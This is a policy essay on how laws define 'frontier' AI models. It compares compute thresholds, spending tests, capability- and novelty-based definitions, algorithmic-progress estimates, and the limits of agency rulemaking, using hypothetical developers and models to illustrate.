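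The objection is correct about the compute threshold on its own. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 would have cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. But a start-up that spent this much on training would be exempt under Anthropic's framework unless it also met one of the financial tests. If the October draft kept those tests, as the spokesperson's description implies, it would not have covered most Silicon Valley companies in 2026.

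*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to the draft, supports this. It counts only five companies that meet the framework's criteria: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That may be an undercount, since Microsoft and Amazon also build models and spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI. Even with those two, the framework would cover only a few companies, all of them well funded.

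"Eventually" is the more defensible part of Sacks's claim. The framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. If the AI industry becomes ten times larger, many more companies will earn $500 million from it, and nearly all of those that train their own general-purpose models will probably exceed 10^25 FLOP. Some of them will be far from the frontier. The framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and Congress could keep the framework from covering these companies by letting the agency raise the thresholds.

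### Who gains from each threshold

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. That month he said it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage. In July 2026 Sacks also opposed efforts to discourage Americans from using Chinese open models, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

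Anthropic has a commercial interest. It sells access to closed models and competes with cheaper open ones, and it filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. A company that already publishes safety plans and system cards would spend less to meet the proposed duties than a rival starting from nothing.

Amodei rejects the charge. He says Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", a group that includes Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his view that regulation can entrench large companies or restrain them, depending on what it contains.

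Other critics think the company's interests pushed its draft in the opposite direction. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because it makes it hard for the government to block a dangerous model and does not let the Commerce Department set safety standards. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Both criticisms could be correct, since a law can cover many companies and still impose few requirements on the largest.

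Sacks has interests of his own. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, and such firms benefit when young companies face fewer costs. His government role also gives his objection more weight than an ordinary investor's. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that he had left his position as AI czar to co-chair the president's council of science advisers.

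### McCandlish's disclosure

Four days after Sacks's remarks of 30 November, Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models, including leading ones, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of the models used markedly less, IT之家 reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it is comparable with the totals that the House bills would count.

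The disclosure weakens Sacks's comparison. If a leading Claude model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a threshold of 10^25 would be an eighth of its training compute, not a hundredth. But McCandlish qualified his statement with "most". Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models and took part in the LessWrong discussion, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Sacks's figure of 10^27 could also be right for other companies' models. Models at the frontier in 2026 probably differed in training compute by a factor of ten or more.

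McCandlish said that many recent improvements came from better algorithms instead of more compute, and that AI is starting to do more of the research that finds such algorithms. Models' abilities could therefore improve faster even if training runs did not grow much. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

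McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That is plausible in terms of how many models would become subject to the rules, but less clear in terms of compliance costs. For example, if Anthropic already has one model above 10^26 and a competitor has none, lowering the threshold would add several Claude models to a compliance programme that Anthropic already runs, while the competitor would have to create a programme.

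### What training compute misses

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies that the number will nearly double each year. Most of those models will probably be well behind the best, but all of them would count as frontier models under the state laws and both House proposals.

Epoch has to estimate many of the figures behind such projections, because the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have made them frontier models under the House proposals. After McCandlish's disclosure, he lowered his estimate to perhaps a quarter of that, which would exclude them. Outsiders trying to predict how many companies a bill would cover can't require developers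 to disclose their totals, though a regulator could.

Nesov's guesses also suggest that better algorithms could quickly make the 10^26 threshold outdated. He thinks that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then make each operation about three times as effective. If he is right, a developer using the new methods could build an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. Another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and only Anthropic's proposed threshold would cover the model.

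The unit of measurement is not entirely stable either, because the House bills count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved. Computers can store the numbers in a model with more or fewer digits, and they process shorter numbers faster. Nesov notes that older chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. A laboratory that switched to shorter numbers could therefore perform several times as many operations for the same money, and might cross the threshold without building a much better model.

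Distilled models can fall below even the lower threshold. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 6 × 10^24 to distill it into a small one. The small model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's proposal, and neither House proposal mentions distillation in its definition of a frontier model.

If the same company made both models, Anthropic's framework would in practice cover the small one, because a covered developer's risk reports must discuss every model it offers to outsiders. If another company distilled the large model, the framework would cover the small one only if that company was itself a covered developer. The framework treats unauthorised copying as a security problem and has developers watch for it and report it, instead of widening the definition.

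The compute used to answer questions, which no training threshold counts, can also vary enormously. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token reply. If a user lets it work through ten million tokens of attempts and corrections, it uses 2 × 10^18, ten thousand times as much. It may solve problems in the long attempt that it could not solve in the short one, but its training compute is the same.

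Developers could measure something that tracks ability more closely than compute does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss even if compute stays the same. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

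None of this makes compute useless as a first filter, and LawAI recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions, tiers and tests of capability.

### Too broad and too narrow at once

Moving a compute threshold may not fix both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, as two hypothetical models show. Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that scores at least 85 on an agreed test of ability. One model, Teal, scores 90 and took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Another, Knot, scores 60 and took 3 × 10^26.

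No compute threshold can cover Teal, which the regulator wants to cover, and exclude Knot, which it doesn't, because Knot used more compute. A threshold of 10^26 covers only Knot, 10^25 covers both, and 5 × 10^26 covers neither. A threshold avoids both kinds of error only if every model the rule is meant to cover used more compute than every model it isn't. Algorithmic progress and distillation make that less likely each year.

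Sacks and Anthropic are therefore worried about different errors, Sacks about companies like Knot's developer and Anthropic about models like Teal. Moving the number can satisfy one of them only by making the other's problem worse, so the money tests matter a great deal. The next table applies the three proposals to four hypothetical developers, assuming that each has trained only the model described and that its finances have not changed for three years.

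| Developer | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model, $10 million in annual revenue and $300 million in annual AI spending | Not covered | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Company with the world's best model, trained with 8 × 10^25, and $2 billion in annual AI revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory that gives away a 3 × 10^26 model, with no revenue and $3 billion in annual AI spending | Not covered | Lowest tier | Covered |
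| Retailer with a mediocre 1.5 × 10^26 model for its own use, $20 billion in annual revenue, none of it from AI, and $400 million in annual AI spending | Large developer | Large developer | Not covered |

Both House proposals put the retailer in a higher category than the company with the world's best model. Anthropic's framework does better on these examples, partly because it counts only revenue from AI. But it exempts the start-up even if its model is dangerous, while the FRONTIER Act would at least require a report.

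### Defining the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on characteristics of the company. For example, the rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a certain amount. They call this entity-based regulation. They would keep regulation based on models, such as California's SB 1047, and regulation based on uses, but give both a smaller role.

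One advantage of this approach is that it can cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of newly discovered algorithmic secrets and the risk of an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system within the company, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A laboratory could have excellent test results for every released model and still fail to stop an employee from taking the method for building the next one. A rule that applies only once a model is released would come too late to prevent that.

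A spending test also avoids most of the problems with a compute test. It works the same way whether the company trained its model efficiently, distilled it from a larger one or gave it more time to answer. The test would cover Teal's developer if the company spent enough, even though Teal took little compute. Companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them. A small firm can be confident it is exempt without calculating anything about its models, which should meet much of Sacks's concern.

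However, companies have some control over what their accounts show. A company could move its research into a subsidiary, or describe AI researchers' salaries as ordinary software costs. To prevent the first, the House proposals count a company's affiliates. The FRONTIER Act also includes spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework do not mention affiliates or define AI research.

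A test based only on spending would cover companies with no general-purpose model. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software, which raises safety problems but is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. All three Washington proposals avoid this by requiring a large model as well as high spending, though the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act requires only the model. The model requirement brings back the weakness of compute thresholds, since a company that spent $5 billion a year but trained all of its models with less than 10^25 FLOP would be outside all three proposals.

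Even a rule that covers the right companies has to specify which of their models need testing, because a large laboratory may release dozens of versions in a year. Anthropic's framework requires a new system card only when a company releases a model that is materially more capable in a risk category than any covered model it has released before, or one of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. This is again a relative definition, but it compares a model with the company's own past models.

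Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if only rich companies can build dangerous models, and its most serious gap is the small company that builds one. A run of 10^26 operations costs far less than $1 billion, although a laboratory also has to pay for staff, experiments and failed attempts. If algorithms improve as quickly as McCandlish expects, a company with a few hundred million dollars may be able to match the leading models of 2026 within a few years. It could also start from an open model and pay only for the final training. A spending threshold of $1 billion would exempt that company, and a lower one would begin to cover the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect.

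## Should a legal definition move with the frontier?

The proposals in Washington set different compute thresholds, but any number Congress chose would start to go out of date immediately. Legislators could accept that so that companies have a rule they can plan around. Or they could write a definition that moves, either by comparing each model with the best available at the time or by having an agency revise the number.

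### The case for a fixed definition

With a fixed compute threshold, a company knows before training whether the law will apply to its model. Under a relative definition, the answer also depends on what its rivals release in the meantime.

A law might cover every model within five points of the best released model on an agreed test. Suppose the best model scores 78, and a company starts training one that it expects to score 75. To comply, the company hires safety staff and pays outside testers. A month before it finishes training, a rival releases a model that scores 84, which raises the cutoff to 79 and ends the company's duties. By then the company has spent money that a competitor saved by correctly guessing the rival's plans.

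The duties would return just as suddenly if the rival withdrew its model. This is plausible, since in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its leading models for about two and a half weeks. A foreign country that compared models with the best available there might have had to lower its threshold for that period and then raise it again.

A company can also acquire legal duties because of another company's release. Anderljung and colleagues considered a compute threshold that falls automatically as benchmark results improve. If a rival shows that 3 × 10^25 operations can now achieve what used to take 10^26, the threshold would fall, and the law would cover a company already planning to use 5 × 10^25.

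A developer may not know how its model compares with the best. Leading laboratories have unreleased models, and Kaplan says they rarely share data like the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. A law could limit the comparison to released models, but then if a laboratory held back its best model, its competitors' models would legally count as frontier for longer.

The other main argument for a fixed definition is that a model does not become safer when a rival overtakes it, as the example of Curlew illustrates. Rank still has some bearing on danger, however. If a better model is freely available without safeguards, criminals have little reason to use the older one, and engineers may already have used similar models to fix the software flaws it could find. But if the better model refuses harmful requests and the older one doesn't, criminals will prefer the older one.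 A regulator would have to examine safeguards and defences to tell which case applies, because it cannot infer either from a model's rank.

A relative definition also ends developers' duties for existing models soonest when AI is improving fastest, which is probably when governments most need information. A company could even end its duties for one model by releasing a better one.

### The case for movement

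Michelle Lopes Maldonado made the opposite case for the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026. She argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover hundreds, while efficient models that may be dangerous stay below it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, likewise describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a few systems. It considers compute thresholds a light burden on industry because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. A fixed threshold gradually loses that advantage. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a yearly review with a similar aim, which is to keep the term "frontier developer" for companies at the frontier.

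The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover even more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Maldonado calls the cost to developers of harmless models "a compliance tax" and adds that over-inclusion makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. It would also strain regulators, because a small office that can study ten safety plans closely could not do the same for three hundred.

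These forecasts may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other laboratories' training compute, as they did Anthropic's. But even half the forecast number would be far more than a handful.

Efficient models near the frontier are not new either. In 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost only some tens of millions of dollars and had not reached the scale of 10^26 FLOP, according to a statement by Mollick quoted on Simon Willison's blog. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training, which it applied to a smaller model.

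Maldonado also says that the existing thresholds have no strong technical basis. That criticism is slightly too strong for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above 10^26 would have been a significant step into the unknown. However, that reason for the threshold applied only until developers had trained such models and learned what they could do.

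She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. The definition would depend on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. She also hopes a federal definition would stop legal definitions from diverging further.

Her proposal has two aims that can conflict. She wants to define the category by dangerous capabilities, but she also wants it to cover relatively few models, and she cites with approval the EU's Article 3(64), which compares models with the most advanced ones. Today both aims may lead to much the same list. But if the number of models able to help a novice make a pathogen grew from five to five hundred, a definition based on that ability would cover all five hundred, while one designed to stay small would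 exclude most of them.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every d months, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C/2^(t/d) after t months. If it halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the cost would fall to about $4.4 million, even if computing itself became no cheaper.

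This is an illustration, because nobody knows d precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the eight-month figure. It analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. If d were 14 months, 10^26 would fall only to 1.7 × 10^25 after three years, while if d were 5 months it would fall to 6.8 × 10^23.

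*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, notes that two other sources imply nearly the same rate. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of running models, not training them.

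Other estimates differ widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from better algorithms at only about 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by the same researchers, tested individual innovations by training small models. Its results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho. Ho's own best guess is ten times a year, counting better data and every stage of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

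*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that the minimum compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The figure depends on how one averages the results.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Equivalent of 10^26 FLOP after three years |
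|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 18 months | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 10 months | 9 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 2 months | 2.4 × 10^22 to 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last column assumes that each rate continues for three years, which is implausible for the fastest rates. At 60 times a year, a single A100 chip running at full speed for two and a half weeks could reproduce a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train three years earlier.

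Most of these estimates rely on very little data, and developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. Ho reports that some calculations from a handful of models implied 30,000-fold gains per year. He also describes a criticism of his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. If that assumption is wrong, the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

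He still thinks a severalfold gain each year is likely, partly because individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a common test of knowledge, which suggests a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

The gains also vary with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from larger training runs, which made better use of a few existing inventions.

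A single value of d would therefore be a poor basis for a statute. A legal threshold that halved every eight months would keep falling even if progress stalled because companies had stopped increasing their compute. Tying the threshold to test results, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would avoid that problem but give developers less notice.

As in the EU's case, keeping up with the largest training runs would require raising the threshold instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites figures showing that the compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 that kept pace would rise to 6.9 × 10^27 over three years. If it instead tracked a constant ability, and the compute needed for that ability halved every eight months, it would fall to 4.4 × 10^24, more than a thousand times lower. An instruction to an agency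 to update the threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two to track.

### Definitions based on capability, risk or novelty

A law can also define frontier models by criteria other than compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses several, including a model's capabilities, the risk it poses and how well regulators understand it.

A definition based on a fixed level of capability does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. For example, a definition covering models that can break into a company's network unaided would apply however little compute was used to train them. But officials can usually measure capability only after training, and even then with difficulty. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a statute could describe the capability in general terms and leave specific tests to regulations.

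A definition based on risk could leave out a highly capable model that had proved harmless. It would also reflect changes outside the model, such as better protection against cyberattacks. But the paper describes the science of rigorous safety evaluation as "still in its infancy".

The third option is what the paper calls an epistemic element, a test of whether regulators already understand a model. It has a precedent in an American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which forbids companies to manufacture a "new chemical substance" without permission. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new, whether or not it is dangerous.

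An AI law could similarly treat a model as "frontier" until officials had learned enough about what it can do. This suits the argument that the newest models deserve attention because they may have undiscovered abilities. It also avoids a weakness of the Seoul definition, under which a model leaves the category when a rival overtakes it, even if officials have not yet studied it.

But models are harder to list than chemicals. A company can check a chemical's composition against the list, but developers update their models frequently, and regulators would have to decide how much change makes a model new. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, they would probably need either a specified procedure for classifying models or a proxy for unknown abilities. The obvious proxy is training compute, which would bring back the problem of efficient models.

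Officials may also have good reason to restrict a model they understand well. The list of known chemicals includes dangerous ones, which other rules have to control. A novelty test for AI would likewise need a separate rule for models with known dangers, and a way to bring a familiar model back into the category if someone discovered a new use for it.

Jakub Pachocki has proposed related limits for AI laboratories. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limit would thus depend on what people had learned, and a laboratory could not cross it just because a competitor had gone further.

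### Four models under six definitions

The next table applies six definitions, as of late 2026, to four hypothetical models:

- The **old leader** came out in 2023 and took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to an estimate for GPT-4, which Epoch AI counts among the models known to exceed 10^25.
- The **large model** came out in early 2025 and took 2 × 10^26. Many newer models are now better.
- The **efficient leader** came out in autumn 2026, took 8 × 10^25 and is among the best in the world. McCandlish's disclosure implies that such models exist.
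- The **distilled model** took 6 × 10^24 in October 2026 and is about as capable as the large model.

The falling threshold in the table starts at 10^26 in October 2023 and halves every eight months. The threshold that applies to a model is the one in force when its training began.

| Definition | Old leader | Large model | Efficient leader | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP, as in California | No | Yes | No | No |
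| More than 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU's presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matches or exceeds the best, as in Seoul | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least as capable as the large model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falling compute threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not yet familiar to regulators | No | No | Yes | Arguable |

If models become dangerous at about the level of the large model, a law meant to control the danger should cover every model except the old leader. The capability test and the falling threshold both do this, but the falling threshold does so only because its halving time of eight months happens to suit these models. With a halving time of 14 months, the threshold would be 1.7 × 10^25 in October 2026, and the law would not cover the distilled model. At Ho's rate of ten times a year, the threshold would be 10^23, which is the European Commission's indicative figure for any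 general-purpose model, so the law would also cover many weak models.

The training date matters too. A threshold of 4.4 × 10^24 applied to every model would cover the old leader, which used more compute than the distilled model only because its developer had poorer methods.

If the law's purpose is instead to learn about new abilities before they spread, it may be right to cover only the efficient leader, as the Seoul definition does. That would suit a duty to test extensively before release, but not duties to protect a model from theft or report accidents, which can remain important after better models appear.

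### Letting an agency revise the number

The legislature could define the concept in statute and let an agency set the numerical threshold. Chayes and colleagues describe any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. For example, a statute might define frontier models as those that could seriously help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and direct an agency to specify how much training compute a model probably needs to do so.

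Such arrangements have failed before. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s defined supercomputers by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to change it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

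An agency therefore needs the power to replace the unit of measurement as well as the number. Training compute could become obsolete as a measure in the same way if developers relied mostly on distillation or on giving models longer to work on each question. The final version of SB 1047 would not have let California's agency replace it.

Updating a definition by regulation is also slow. An American federal agency that wants to amend a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, allow time for comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The steps up to publication can take several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right when proposed would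 be eight times too high two years later.

Some of this delay is avoidable. Agencies can skip the waiting period, or even public comment, if they have good cause. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline for the final rule. But comments can reveal mistakes, and a small developer may have no other chance to explain how a new number would affect it.

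Courts can also limit what an agency does. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now adopt an agency's interpretation only if they find it persuasive.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. An energy law regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Energy Department issued a rule covering motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Today a court might decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

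A federal law that used the words "frontier model" without explicitly authorising an agency to define them would invite the same kind of lawsuit. Congress can largely avoid this by giving an agency clear authority to set and update the definition, but it also has to decide how broad that authority should be. An agency that can change only the compute figure may be unable to respond to a breakthrough that makes compute a poor measure. Letting the agency use any criterion means unelected officials will decide which companies the law covers, and the courts may object.

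Since a 2022 case about power plants, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can claim power over matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test, because developers have learned to build leading models with little compute. A court hostile to regulation might find that even a general power to update the definition did not clearly authorise the new test. Congress could reduce this risk by including capability in the original statute as a criterion the agency may use.

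Even a clear power to revise a threshold helps only if officials use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the European Commission's power to amend its thresholds as a model, but as of July 2026 the Commission had not changed the 10^25 figure. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could not lower its thresholds.

A statute could deal with this by requiring the agency each year to either publish a new figure or explain why the old one is still right. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests calibrating a compute threshold against tests of what models can do. The agency could find the model that reached a dangerous ability with the least compute and set the threshold somewhat below that amount. If that model used 4 × 10^25 operations in 2027, the threshold might be 2 × 10^25. If another developer's model reached the same ability with 10^25 a year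 later, the agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24.

Developers would still know the threshold in advance if each training run were subject to the one in force when it began. That protection would have to expire after perhaps a year, or companies would start token training runs early to keep an old threshold. The law could continue to cover a model until officials found that the model no longer posed the danger, even if many other models had become more capable.

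This scheme would not work indefinitely. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^23 in six years. That much compute would cost about $200,000 at 2023 prices, and a threshold that low would cover very many small developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to focus on regulating how people use them and protecting society from dangerous uses.
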